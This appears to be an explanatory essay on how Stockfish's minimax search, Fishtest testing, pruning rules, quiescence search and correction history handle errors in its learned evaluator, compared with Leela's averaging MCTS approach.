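Leela's role complicates the use of Stockfish as evidence against the averaging claim. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on Leela's newer networks, describes how the project follows AlphaZero in playing games against itself using MCTS. Leela's network learns to predict which moves the search chose and who won, and the improved network then guides the search in the next games. Leela's network was therefore trained on games whose moves were chosen by an averaging search, and Stockfish's network was trained on Leela's scores. If averaging made those games better, it helped make Stockfish's evaluator accurate. A defender of the averaging claim could argue that minimax is safe in Stockfish only because an averaging search had already dealt with the worst errors.

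How directly the averages from Leela's tree search affect Stockfish depends on how Leela scores the positions. If a Leela network rescored the data for Stockfish 19 without search, the targets contain no averages over a tree, and averaging contributed only indirectly, through the games that network learned from.

But the averaging claim is about search during play, regardless of where the evaluator came from. Stockfish's network is far smaller than its teacher and cannot copy it exactly, so it has errors of its own. Stockfish's search compares the network's scores without averaging them. A good teacher can make the errors smaller or rarer. If that is enough to make minimax work, then search over a learned evaluator can work without averaging, provided the evaluator is accurate enough. Averaging is one way to help produce such an evaluator.

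Training on Leela's data may not be necessary to get a strong network. The 2020 network learned from Stockfish's own alpha-beta searches, and in the Stockfish team's test of 60,000 short games it made the engine about 93 Elo points stronger than the handcrafted evaluator did. Switching to Leela's data brought a much smaller gain at first. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) reports that the first network trained on that data scored 3.6 Elo points above its predecessor in 10,000 short games and 2.7 points above it in 10,000 longer ones, with margins of error almost as large as the gains.

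Other engines do well without Leela's data. In *Beyond Stockfish and Leela*, Hartmann (2025) tested engines on a CPU with two minutes per game plus one second per move, and listed the source of each engine's training data. These are five of the engines.

| Engine | Rating | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | 3500 | Leela |
| Obsidian 16 | 3400 | Leela |
| PlentyChess 6 | 3373 | Its own |
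| Alexandria 8 | 3339 | Leela |
| Integral 7 | 3311 | Its own |

PlentyChess is 127 rating points behind Stockfish but ahead of Alexandria, which uses Leela's data. The engines also differ in their searches, and Hartmann thinks search still separates Stockfish from the rest, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of Leela's data. But PlentyChess does show that an engine can get close to the top with data it generates itself. A cleaner test would train the same Stockfish network twice on the same positions, once with Leela's scores and once with scores from alpha-beta searches of similar strength.

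### How Fishtest decides

A training run saves many versions of the network. The trainer's Stockfish documentation describes a script that plays games between these versions and ranks them by their results instead of their loss. The best candidate goes to Fishtest, which distributes test games across volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires a new network, like a change to the search, to go through one test at a short time limit and another at a long one.

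Fishtest plays games in pairs, with the two versions swapping sides and replaying the same opening. If an opening strongly favours White, each version tends to win once and the pair is tied, so the opening adds little noise. A pair has five possible scores, from two losses to two wins.

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses as the results come in, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. In the short test, the hypotheses are that the new version is no better (0 points) and that it is 2 points better, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. The long test uses 0.5 and 2.5. The points are in normalized Elo, which measures a lead relative to the noise in the results. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that, with this unit, the expected length of a test depends only on the two values being tested,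 whatever the openings or the share of draws.

After each batch of games, Fishtest calculates how many times more probable the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). The change passes if the LLR reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. These limits are plus and minus the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, and they give each kind of wrong decision a probability of about 5%.

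A good approximation for the running total is

LLR ≈ N × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2).

Here N is the number of games, and t is the new version's average score per game minus ½, divided by the standard deviation per game. The two hypotheses correspond to t₀ and t₁, which are the normalized Elo limits divided by 347.4. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026) records a network that passed its short test after 32,000 games. The formula gives the following contribution from each type of pair.

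| Result of the pair for the new network | Pairs | LLR from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 148 | +0.0219 | +3.25 |
| A win and a draw | 3,987 | +0.0110 | +43.67 |
| Level | 8,024 | −0.00003 | −0.27 |
| A draw and a loss | 3,717 | −0.0110 | −40.96 |
| Two losses | 124 | −0.0220 | −2.73 |
| Sum | 16,000 | | +2.96 |

The LLR moves up and down by about a hundredth at a time, like a random walk with a slight drift, until it reaches a limit. In this test the new network won 4,135 pairs and lost 3,841, a lead of about 3.5 ordinary Elo points. Pairing the games nearly halved the variance of the result, compared with 32,000 independent games with the same wins, draws and losses.

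The long test of the same network took 149,646 games because the network's lead shrank to about 1.3 Elo points and the test required a larger gain. Fishtest needs about 160,000 short games on average to decide on a change that makes no difference, and about 260,000 for one whose effect is halfway between the two hypotheses. Fewer than one useless change in 400 should pass both tests by luck, but some will if enough are tried.

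By November 2026, Fishtest had played over 10.3 billion games, using more than 20,900 years of processor time. It uses a statistical check to find volunteers' machines whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's.

The developers apply the test flexibly. For changes with other benefits, such as simpler code, they use limits of −1.75 and 0.25, which require only that the new version not be noticeably worse. The August 2026 network failed even this looser test at the short time limit, after 376,800 games. They accepted it anyway because it was strong in very long games and the new method trained about 5% faster, as tony notes.

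### What selection by games catches and misses

A network whose errors lead its search to bad moves should lose games to the old version and fail on Fishtest, however closely it matches its teacher. A lower loss does not always mean a stronger network. In 2020 Linscott found that Stockfish's best network had a higher loss, under his loss function, than the weaker networks his team was training. The first network trained on Leela's data also passed its test, even though its loss was erratic and fell more slowly than usual.

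The networks in Stockfish are therefore the ones that played best under a minimax search. If an error in some type of position misleads minimax but would average out under MCTS, it counts against a network on Fishtest but would matter little in Leela. The AlphaZero passage doesn't cover evaluators chosen this way. This selection is coarse, because a test measures how well a whole network plays and doesn't identify which of its tens of millions of weights are at fault. It is also limited to the networks that training produces. The developers use game results to judge filters, values of λ and loss functions as well, so testing influences training too.

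The test misses errors that rarely arise. Suppose a fault loses the engine half a point in one game out of 10,000. This lowers its rating by about 0.03 Elo points, and in a test of 32,000 games the fault would occur about three times. The network in the table won 318 more games than it lost, so three half-points would not have changed the outcome of the test.

Errors that both versions share are harder still to detect. Developers often retrain the current network instead of starting again, and the old and new training data overlap, so the two versions are likely to misjudge many of the same positions. If both overrate a certain attack for White, each will aim for it as White and avoid it as Black. The error hurts both equally, so the pair of games tends to end level and the LLR changes little.

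A version of Stockfish can do better in tests and still seem to misjudge a particular position, as happened with the small second network that Stockfish used until May 2026. In one of the very long test games for the network's removal, a developer found a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out despite having much less material. The version that still had the small network seemed to misjudge it, because the large material difference sent every position to that network. Yet removing the network failed the test at very long time limits, losing about half an Elo point over 386,998 games, and also failed the test at short time limits. Anematode removed the network anyway, partly to avoid maintaining two designs.

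## Alpha-beta search and selective depth

Networks are chosen for Stockfish by how well they play inside its own search, which differs greatly from textbook minimax. The search starts from alpha-beta, an algorithm that returns the exact minimax value, and adds rules that give up exactness to search deeper. Many of these rules use the network's scores to decide what to skip. The AlphaZero argument deals with errors at the leaves, but errors in Stockfish's network can also make the search skip the wrong parts of the tree before it reaches them.

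### The algorithm

Alpha-beta search explores the tree depth-first and keeps track of two numbers. Alpha is the score we can already guarantee by choosing a different move earlier in the line. Beta is the score the opponent can already hold us to by choosing differently earlier. The search starts at the root with alpha at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity.

```
value(position, depth, alpha, beta):
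    if depth = 0 or the game is over: return the score for us
    if we are to move:
        best = −infinity
        for each move:
            best  = max(best, value(next position, depth − 1, alpha, beta))
            alpha = max(alpha, best)
            if alpha ≥ beta: leave the loop
    else:
        best = +infinity
        for each reply:
            best = min(best, value(next position, depth − 1, alpha, beta))
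            beta = min(beta, best)
            if alpha ≥ beta: leave the loop
    return best
```

In the example tree from the first section, the search looks at A first. The replies score 3, 5 and 4, so A is worth 3 and alpha rises to 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B can be worth at most 2. That is less than A's 3, so the search skips B's other two replies, worth 9. Those two scores could have been 20 or −50 without changing the result at the root. All three replies to C score above 3, so the search has to look at each of them, and C is worth 4. The search finds the right move and value after evaluating seven of the nine leaves.

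The saving depends on move order. If the search had started with C, alpha would have been 4 from then on, and one reply each would have been enough to dismiss A and B, for a total of five leaves. If B's replies had come in the order 9, 9, 2, the search would have had to examine all three.

Five is the fewest possible for a tree of this shape. With b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the smallest number of leaves that settles the minimax value is

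b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. To prove that the root is worth at least 4, we need one good move on each of our turns but must consider every reply. To prove that it is worth at most 4, we need every move of ours but only one good reply to each. In both proofs the tree branches on only half of the plies. The two proofs share one leaf, hence the −1.

Chess positions have an average of 35 to 38 legal moves, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. With 35 moves per position and a depth of 8 plies, alpha-beta with perfect move ordering examines 3,001,249 leaves, compared with about 2.25 trillion for full minimax. Perfect ordering roughly doubles the depth an engine can reach in a given time. Strong programs come close to it, according to Plaat, because the first move they try is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

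With the same evaluator and depth, plain alpha-beta returns exactly the value that full minimax would. The root score is still the minimax value of the whole tree, including the leaves that the search skipped. If minimax carries an evaluator's largest errors to the root, alpha-beta does too.

### Finding the best move early

Stockfish orders moves well mainly by using the results of its earlier searches. In iterative deepening, the engine searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on until time runs out. The shallow searches take little of the total time, and they provide a move to play if the search is cut off and a good guess at which moves to try first in the next iteration.

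In the 2025 Stockfish source code, each iteration begins with a narrow window between alpha and beta, extending as little as 5 internal units either side of a running average of the leading move's earlier scores. About 356 units make a displayed lead of one pawn, which the Stockfish FAQ defines as a 50% chance of winning. If the result falls outside the window, the engine widens it and searches again. The running average helps place the window but does not replace the minimax score.

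For each position, the transposition table stores a score, the depth of the search that produced it, whether the score is exact or only a bound, and the best move. Different move orders often lead to the same position, so several branches can use the result of one search. Away from the main line, Stockfish can reuse a stored score if it comes from a search at least as deep as the one it needs. Otherwise it still tries the stored move first. It orders the remaining moves partly by their history, ranking a move higher after it causes a cutoff and lower after it fails to.

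Reusing scores is slightly inexact, because identical positions can differ in how close they are to a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule. Stockfish stops taking scores from the transposition table once 90 of the 100 plies allowed by the fifty-move rule have passed. This is a "partial workaround", according to a comment in the code.

Principal variation search relies on the first move usually being the best. The engine searches that move with the full window. For each later move, it sets beta just above alpha, which causes more cutoffs but shows only whether the move beats the best one so far. If it does, the engine searches it again with a wider window to get its score. Plaat reports that this reduces the number of leaves searched by around 20% in tournament programs. On artificial game trees, *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* finds a substantial advantage over plain alpha-beta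 when the trees are deep but finite, although the search effort of both methods grows at the same rate in the limit.

Principal variation search still returns the exact minimax value, and the other methods in this group would too if every stored score came from exactly the right depth and history. But even with perfect move ordering, each extra ply in these searches multiplies the number of leaves by about √35, or 5.9, while Stockfish's growth factor is far smaller.

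### Skipping moves on a static score

Stockfish scores every position for the side to move. Alpha is the score that side can already get elsewhere in the search. If a position scores beta or more, Stockfish stops searching it, because the opponent has an earlier choice that is at least as good for them and can avoid the position.

Several rules end a search or skip a move based on the network's score for a position, called the static score. The examples below are from the 2025 code and leave out its smaller adjustments.

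| Rule | What Stockfish skips | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razoring | Everything but a short search, mainly of captures | The static score is far below alpha | 1,721 units below, with 2 plies left |
| Futility pruning of a position | The whole search below the position | The static score is far above beta | About 510 units above, with 5 plies left |
| Futility pruning of a move | One quiet move | The static score is far below alpha | 494 units below, with 3 plies left after reductions |
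| Late move pruning | The remaining quiet moves | The engine has already tried enough moves | 6 moves with 3 plies left, or 12 if the static score has risen since the side's last turn |

A quiet move is one that does not capture and, for these rules, does not give check. Stockfish's *General terms* explains futility pruning on the grounds that quiet moves seldom improve a position by much. A side several hundred units short of alpha is therefore unlikely to make up the difference with one.

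The engine relies on the network's score more in some positions than in others. If the transposition table holds a suitable search result, the rules that apply to whole positions use that result instead of the network's score. If the engine has corrected the static score based on earlier searches of similar positions, it increases the margin for pruning the position by nearly the size of the correction.

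Null-move pruning also begins with the static score but checks it with a search. If that score is above beta, the engine has the side to move pass and searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the result is still above beta, a real move would almost certainly keep it there, so the engine stops searching the position. With 12 plies left and a static score 500 units above beta, the reduction is 11 plies, so the engine searches one ply instead of twelve.

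The inference fails in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move. Stockfish therefore skips the rule when the side to move has only its king and pawns. When 16 or more plies remain, it also repeats the reduced search from the real position before accepting the result, with null moves turned off for the first part of that search.

### Reducing late moves and searching them again

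Moves late in the order are unlikely to be best, so late move reductions save work by first searching them less deeply, without dropping them completely. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, the method became popular in 2005, after two open-source engines had used it: Fruit and Stockfish's ancestor, Glaurung. Most programs search the first three or four moves to full depth, but Stockfish can reduce every move after the first.

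Its basic reduction, in plies, is roughly

0.52 × ln(depth) × ln(move number) + 1.06.

The tenth move at depth 12 is thus searched about four plies less deeply. If the static score has not improved since the side's last turn, the first term grows by 37%. The engine reduces a move less if it has a good history, if the position is on the principal variation, or if earlier searches heavily corrected the network's score in similar positions. It reduces quiet moves more when the stored best move is a capture.

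If the tenth move still loses four plies after these adjustments, the engine searches it to 7 plies instead of 11, with the narrow window. Usually the score does not beat alpha, and the engine moves on. If it does beat alpha, the engine searches the move again to 11 plies, or to 12 if the first score was more than 65 units above the best so far, or to 10 if it was less than 9 units above. If the position is on the principal variation and the score still beats alpha, a third search with an open window follows. A late move therefore has to pass at least one deeper search before the engine can choose it in that position.

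The engine does not recheck low scores from the reduced search, so if that search underrates a move, the engine drops it for the rest of that iteration.

### Extending the only good move

Extensions take some lines past the nominal depth. The singular extension, developed by the Deep Thought team before Deep Blue, applies when one move seems much better than all the others. The whole line then depends on that move, so misjudging it would badly distort the line's evaluation.

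To test whether the best move from the transposition table is clearly better than the alternatives, Stockfish searches the other moves to about half the normal depth. At depth 12, this means five plies. If no alternative comes within about 13 units of the stored move's score, the engine extends the stored move by one to three plies. The test can also shorten the search. If an alternative reaches beta, the engine treats the position as having more than one good move and stops searching that position. In some other cases, it reduces the stored move by two or three plies.

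Singular extensions rely on a search rather than a single static score, though that search uses the network at its own leaves. In code comments reprinted in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018), the Stockfish developers estimated that singular extensions were worth about 60 Elo points and razoring, a static rule, about 2. Those figures are for the handcrafted evaluator and may be quite different with a network. Stockfish had used a restricted form of the extension since version 1.6 in 2009. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* quotes a comment from the time that it was apparently the main reason for that version's large gain in strength.

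### What a reported depth means

When Stockfish reports depth 30, it has reached the thirtieth iteration, but it has not examined every possible line to thirty plies. According to *General terms*, the number has no simple connection to the depth the engine actually searches. Most lines end much earlier, while extensions and capture searches take some lines well beyond it. The engine also reports a selective depth, the length of the longest line it has followed on the principal variation. After some failed windows at the root, even the first call to the search uses a smaller depth than the reported one.

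Stockfish's *Useful data* lists how many positions each version needed to reach each depth, in one search from the starting position.

| Version | Positions for depth 25 | Positions for depth 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 10 | 25.8 million | 120.6 billion |
| Last version before NNUE, July 2020 | 9.9 million | 23.5 billion |
| Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE | 8.6 million | 21.1 billion |
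| Stockfish 15.1 | 3.3 million | 0.84 billion |
| Stockfish 17 | 2.9 million | 0.36 billion |

Stockfish 17 reached depth 50 after about 423 million positions. The fiftieth root of that number is 1.49, so on average each extra ply multiplied the work by about one and a half. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta with 35 moves per position would need 105 million leaves for depth 10 and 1.9 billion for depth 11. A search that reports depth 50 has thus looked at too few positions to complete an exact search of eleven plies. (The starting position has only 20 legal moves, so the comparison is a rough one.)

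Adding the network hardly changed the size of the search tree. The last version without it searched 23.5 billion positions to reach depth 49, and Stockfish 12, which introduced it, searched 21.1 billion. Over the following releases, the number fell by a factor of 59. A more accurate evaluator makes it safer to prune on static scores, which may explain how the developers could narrow the search so much. But they were also tuning the pruning rules over the same period, and it is impossible to tell from the counts how much each contributed.

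The counts also don't mean that Stockfish 17 does the same work as Stockfish 10 with a 338th of the effort, because depth 49 in one version is a different search from depth 49 in the other. Comparisons between engines are even less reliable. One participant in the forum thread *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?* (2023) recalled that the engine Rybka was notorious for displaying false depths, and another pointed out that programs count depth differently even when they aren't designed to mislead.

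### How errors enter through pruning

Plain alpha-beta evaluates only the leaves. Stockfish also uses the network's scores for positions higher in the tree to choose which leaves to search, so the root value can be wrong even if the network evaluates every leaf correctly.

Suppose the nine scores in the example tree come from further search and are all correct. After C, the opponent is to move. If the network greatly overrates the opponent's position there, futility pruning can end the search at once, and the engine rejects C. It then plays A, which is worth 3, instead of C, which is worth 4. This error typically affects sound sacrifices, because the side that makes one is behind in material until the compensation appears.

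The same kind of error can also make a bad move look good by hiding the opponent's best reply. Suppose the network greatly overrates our position after the reply to B that is worth 2. The engine prunes that reply because it looks bad for the opponent, B's value becomes 9, and the engine picks B. B is two points worse for us than C, and the root score of 9 overstates B's true value by seven points.

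Stockfish is better protected against overrating a bad move than against wrongly rejecting a good one. When a move beats alpha on the principal variation, the engine searches it again with an open window and turns off futility pruning of whole positions along the resulting line. This second search could catch the error about B, particularly if the engine tries the refutation first. If the refutation comes late in the move order, the engine still starts with narrow, reduced searches of it, which may miss it again. When the engine wrongly rejects a move such as C, it does not reconsider that move until the next iteration.

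Later iterations correct many of these mistakes because the rules prune less when more plies remain below a position. The margin for razoring grows from 1,721 units at two plies to 8,336 at five, which is more than twenty pawns. Futility pruning of whole positions stops at 14 plies. With nine plies left, late move pruning starts only at the forty-second move, and most positions don't have that many. An error that hides a move near the root in one iteration will therefore probably stop mattering a few iterations later, but the pruning continues further down the tree, where there are more positions to misjudge.

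Stockfish also limits the size of some of these errors as it passes scores up the tree. When it prunes a position whose score is above beta, it returns beta plus only a third of the excess. When a search ends above beta with d plies left, it normally returns (d × score + beta)/(d + 1), so with one ply left it halves the excess. Both formulas pull the score toward beta before the engine stores it or passes it on. But they mix one score with a bound rather than averaging over different positions, so unrelated errors don't cancel as they might in MCTS.

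Pruning can make Stockfish miss a forced mate until it searches much deeper than the mate's length. Plain minimax finds a mate in 8 at depth 15, because the mating move is the fifteenth ply. In *What is the meaning of depth in engine analysis ?*, a user of the chess site Lichess posted a mate in 8 that Stockfish 10 had not found at depth 21. White mostly makes quiet bishop and king moves and gives up two bishops, which is the sort of play these rules tend to skip. According to an estimate in the Stockfish FAQ, the engine discards over 90% of moves and so misses some short mates until it reaches high depths.

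*Useful data* also reports a test of how much such omissions weaken Stockfish in ordinary games. Stockfish can report its best two lines instead of one, which forces it to search for the best alternative to its first choice. At a fixed depth of 18, this made the engine 46 Elo points stronger, and reporting five lines made it 64 points stronger. Some of the gain may come from the extra results in the transposition table, but it suggests that the normal search at that depth regularly misses better moves. With equal time instead of equal depth, reporting two lines lowered Stockfish 15.1's strength by 97 points. The wider search found moves that the narrow one had missed, but the loss of depth weakened play more than those moves improved it.

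## How the search checks and corrects evaluations

One bad score from the network can make the search prune a move it should have examined. Other parts of Stockfish replace or adjust the network's scores before they reach the root. Most of them compare the network's score for a position with its scores for later positions. They catch errors that show up within a few moves, but they can miss an error shared by every position the search reaches.

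### Playing out the captures

Suppose material is level and the last ply of the search is White's queen taking a pawn on d5 that a black pawn on e6 defends. If a pawn counts as 100 centipawns and a queen as 900, White is now 100 ahead, but Black can take the queen next move and leave White 800 behind. An engine that stopped at White's capture would score it as a pawn won and might well play it. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

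When the depth runs out, Stockfish therefore starts a quiescence search, which considers only captures, or ways out of check if the side to move is in check. In the example, it begins with the static score from Black's side, −100. Black can accept that score without capturing anything, which is called standing pat, or take the queen. If Black takes the queen, White has nothing to capture and stands pat at −800, which is +800 for Black. Black prefers +800 to −100, so the main search receives a score of −800 for White's capture instead of +100.

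Black needs the option to stand pat because captures are not compulsory in chess. Suppose material is level and Black's only capture is queen takes defended pawn. A search limited to captures would force Black to give up the queen for a pawn and return a score 800 centipawns too low. The Chess Programming Wiki justifies standing pat by assuming that some move, quiet or not, is usually at least as good as the current score. A single attacked piece does not break this assumption because, as Muller and Schüle discuss in *Cutoffs in Quiescence Search*, White can't capture anything while it is Black's turn. But if a White knight attacks Black's queen and rook at once, there may be no move that saves both, and standing pat still returns a score that counts both.

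Standing pat also keeps the network close to the calm positions it was trained on. In play, the engine never uses the network to score a position in check, and the quiescence search normally keeps a static score only if it finds no better capture for the side to move. In the example, the network scores the position with the queen under attack, but the search then discards that score.

The quiescence search stops before trying any captures if the static score is already beta or more, because a capture could only raise the score further. If the network has overrated the side to move, the search doesn't check that mistake at that depth. As in the main search, the 2025 code keeps only part of the excess over beta when it returns the score, in this case half. One change to how the engine handles this static score, called the stand-pat score, on the principal variation gained about 1.8 Elo points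 in 82,506 long games, according to the counts in Next Chess Move's *Adjust stand pat in qsearch on pv nodes*.

The quiescence search has its own pruning rules. After the first two moves, it skips most captures that aren't promotions, checks or recaptures on the square where the last move landed. It also skips captures that would lose more than 75 internal units, about a fifth of a pawn, according to a quick count of the exchanges on the target square.

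How much strength a quiescence search adds depends on the evaluator. Madsen, in *Quiescence Search doesn't improve strength*, responds to another programmer's tests on a small engine. Adding a quiescence search to an evaluator that only counted material gained 50 Elo points. With an evaluator that also scored each piece by its square, the same search gained about 300. Once the search stopped evaluating positions in the middle of exchanges, the better evaluator's knowledge of piece placement became more useful.

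The quiescence search does not correct the network's errors about calm positions. If the network overrates White's attack by a pawn and no capture is pending, the quiescence search returns the overrated score. It also misses most quiet threats, such as a move that prepares mate, because it searches neither the threat nor the quiet defences.

### Results that need no estimate

The rules of chess settle the score of some positions. Stockfish gives checkmate a value beyond anything the network can produce, minus one unit for each ply between the root and the mate, so quicker mates score higher. Stalemate scores zero. A repetition in the main search randomly scores one unit above or below zero, to avoid blindness to threefold repetition, according to a comment in the code. If the side to move could return to an earlier position on its next move, the engine immediately credits it with at least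 a draw.

In the 2025 code, the quiescence search recognises checkmate but not stalemate, because it doesn't generate quiet moves unless the side to move is in check. The network therefore still scores a stalemate at the edge of the main search, until the next iteration searches one ply deeper. The Stockfish 18 announcement reports that the newer search detects stalemates much better.

Tablebases supply further exact results. During the search, Stockfish looks up a position only if neither side can still castle and the fifty-move counter is zero, meaning the last move was a capture or a pawn move. A tablebase win scores less than a checkmate but more than any estimate, because the engine caps the network's score just below the tablebase range. Since version 16, Stockfish has displayed such a win as a lead of 200 pawns.

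Minimax passes these values up unchanged. Suppose the network scores a move at +150 for us, but one of the opponent's twenty replies leads to an endgame that the tablebase lists as lost for us. Minimax then scores the move as a loss, whatever the network's scores for the other nineteen replies. A move is a proven win for us only if every reply loses for the opponent. The engine tries not to accept wins without proof. For example, it ignores a winning score that comes from letting one side pass, and it downgrades a stored mate that might come too late under the fifty-move rule.

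Stockfish's wiki lists how much tablebases add to the engine's playing strength at short time limits. Tables for up to six pieces added 15.8 Elo points to Stockfish 11, the last release with only a handcrafted evaluator. The gain fell to 7.2 points in Stockfish 12, rose to 11.1 in the next version, and fell to 2.7 by Stockfish 15. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Uski quotes a later test of Stockfish 17.1 that found a gain of 1.3 points over 50,000 games, with a margin of error of 1.5. The network and search together still misjudge some of these endgames, but the mistakes now seldom lose the engine points against an otherwise identical opponent. When the board holds more pieces than the tables cover, they help only if the search can reach a smaller endgame.

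### Correction history

Correction history corrects for the network's recurring errors. Suppose the network overrates White whenever the pawns are locked in a certain way. Searching such a position then gives a lower score than the network did. The engine records the difference and lowers the network's score the next time that pawn structure appears.

After a search, the 2025 code computes an adjustment

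b = (search result − static score) × depth / 8,

limited to the range −256 to 256. The static score here already includes earlier corrections, and deeper searches count for more. The engine multiplies b by a fixed weight for each of five tables and updates one entry in each. Stockfish's 2026 source file on its history tables gives the rule for an entry c:

new c = c + b − c × |b| / 1024.

The last term keeps every entry between −1024 and 1024 and gradually reduces the influence of older evidence. The engine corrects a static score by multiplying the five entries by a second set of weights and adding the results.

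| Table | What positions must share to use the same entry | Weight in the update | Weight in the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | The squares of all pawns | 0.87 | 0.059 |
| Minor pieces | The squares of kings, knights and bishops | 1.14 | 0.057 |
| White's pieces | The squares of White's king and pieces | 1.27 | 0.070 |
| Black's pieces | The squares of Black's king and pieces | 1.27 | 0.070 |
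| Last two moves | The piece and destination of each | 1.12 | 0.049 |

The first four tables also separate positions by whose turn it is. If every entry were at its limit, the correction would be 312 units, or about 88 centipawns.

In this example, the network gives +100 centipawns to a series of positions that share all five entries, while depth-8 searches keep returning +60. The gap of 40 centipawns is about 142 internal units. If the entries start at zero, the first b is −142. The entries then become −123, −161, −179, −179 and −158, and the correction is −49 units, or −14 centipawns.

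| Search | Static score used | Search result | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100 | +60 | −14 |
| 2 | +86 | +60 | −21 |
| 3 | +79 | +60 | −26 |
| 4 | +74 | +60 | −29 |
| 5 | +71 | +60 | −32 |

Each search closes part of the remaining gap. Real positions rarely share all five entries. A position with only the pawns in common would get a correction of only 2 centipawns after the first search. Unrelated positions can also share an entry by accident, because each table has a limited number of slots.

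When learning from searches, the engine skips positions in check and those where the best move is a capture, since a gap between the static score and the search score there probably reflects a tactic and not the pawn structure. A search that ends at or above beta shows only that the position is worth at least that much, so the engine may use it only to raise the static score. Searches that fail to reach alpha can only lower it.

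Stockfish took the idea of correction history from the engine Caissa. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* records the first version, which had only the pawn table and could change a score by at most 32 units. It gained about 1.6 Elo points in 97,422 long games. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240909-1543*, added a table indexed by the number of pieces of each kind, which gained about 1.1 points. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, then followed the engines Sirius and Starzix by adding tables for the major pieces, the minor pieces and each side's non-pawn pieces. That version passed its long test after only 10,626 games, with a gain of about 8.7 points. The table for the last two moves, from Tutkun (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20241012-1430*, added about 1.6. These figures are probably too high, since Fishtest stops a test as soon as the new version is far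 enough ahead.

Novák (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141*, removed the table for major pieces and gave the others slightly more weight, and the engine passed the test for being no weaker. The 2025 code also no longer has the table for piece counts.

Each Stockfish processor thread used to keep its own correction tables. anematode (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042*, let the threads share them, so that one thread could use corrections another had recorded for the same pawn structure. In short games, this added about 2 Elo points with 8 threads and about 11 with 256.

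Large corrections also make the engine prune less. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*, applied this to futility pruning and gained about 0.7 points over 545,504 short games. Viren6 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250112-2036*, used the corrections to adjust search extensions, which lost 4.4 points in short games but passed testing at very long time limits. Searching doubtful positions more deeply takes time that short games don't allow.

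The constants keep changing. FauziAkram (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251005-0725*, gained about 1 point by updating upward and downward corrections differently, and Xu (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251101-1036*, simplified the update again a month later. The method was still in use in August 2026, when Paprzycki (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301*, made the engine fetch some entries earlier to save time.

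Correction history also uses averaging, but not in the way the AlphaZero argument describes. Each entry combines the gaps between static evaluation and search result from many searches, and settles near the typical gap. The correction therefore removes the error that similar positions share and leaves the errors that vary between them, which is roughly the reverse of what averaging does in MCTS. Correction history does not directly answer the argument of Silver and colleagues, but it can stop the search from favoring groups of similar positions that the evaluator overrates.

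The correction also compares the network with itself, because the search result comes from the network's scores at later positions. If the network overrates the current position and those later ones by the same 50 centipawns, the gap is zero and the engine adjusts nothing. If the later scores are wrong instead, an entry can store a false correction.

### Adjustments within the evaluation

Before the correction, the engine has already changed the network's output in several ways. The most important for stubborn errors is the fifty-move adjustment. The rule allows a draw after 100 plies without a capture or pawn move, and the 2025 code reduces the score v as the count n rises:

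v becomes v × (1 − n/212).

A lead of 300 centipawns shrinks to 229 after 50 plies without a capture or pawn move, and to 158 after 100. This gives the side that is ahead a reason to make progress before its score falls further. The formula never changes which side is ahead, and it preserves the order of scores among positions with the same number of such plies.

This adjustment can help correction history detect the network's error in a fortress. Suppose the network gives +300 to every position in the fortress. Comparing those scores alone would reveal no error. But if the stronger side has no useful capture or pawn move, a line of 30 plies ends at a score of about +258, so the search returns 42 centipawns less than the static score. The correction tables can record that gap. To the extent that later positions share the same table entries, the correction lowers their scores too, so the gap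 remains and the correction can keep growing towards its limit. This may partly explain why the Stockfish 18 announcement credits its search changes, including correction history, with much better evaluation of fortresses. Even at its limit of 88 centipawns, the correction would leave a fortress that the network scores at +300 looking close to won.

Other adjustments account for uncertainty or favour certain kinds of position. The network produces two numbers, one from the direct path that adds up piece values and one from the small layers, and the engine slightly reduces their combined score when they disagree. It also increases the score when more material is on the board, by 0.7% for each pawn. A term called optimism favours the side that the search currently scores as better, and has more effect when the position is complicated or full of pieces. It makes an engine that is ahead tend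 to keep the game complex, whether or not the network's evaluation is correct.

Until the developers removed the small second network in 2026, Stockfish also used its large network to check the small one directly. If the small network scored a position at less than about two thirds of a pawn either way, the engine rescored it with the large network. The check caught only errors that produced a suspiciously balanced score. If the small network wrongly scored a fortress as winning, the engine did not rescore it.

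### Searching again

Each new iteration replaces many leaf scores with the results of searches below them, without needing to identify which scores are wrong. If the network overrates a position because its score doesn't reflect a quiet fork two plies later, the error can determine the chosen move at one depth and disappear within the next few.

Stockfish spends extra time when a deeper search contradicts an earlier one. In the 2025 code, if the score has fallen by about 11 centipawns both since the previous move and over the last four iterations, the engine plans to think for about 2.3 times as long as it would with a steady score. A falling score therefore gets more checking than a rising one. The engine moves sooner when every iteration gives a similar score, even if the network has overrated the move.

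The wiki data roughly show how much longer searches improve play. In matches against Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 gained about 183 Elo points when its time rose from 10 to 80 seconds per game, with the time added per move rising in proportion. The same eightfold increase from 60 to 480 seconds gained about 118. Longer searches also find better moves for reasons unrelated to the network's errors, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of correcting those errors. But the gains do show that, at least at these time limits, the main effect of searching more positions is not to expose the search to more that the network overrates.

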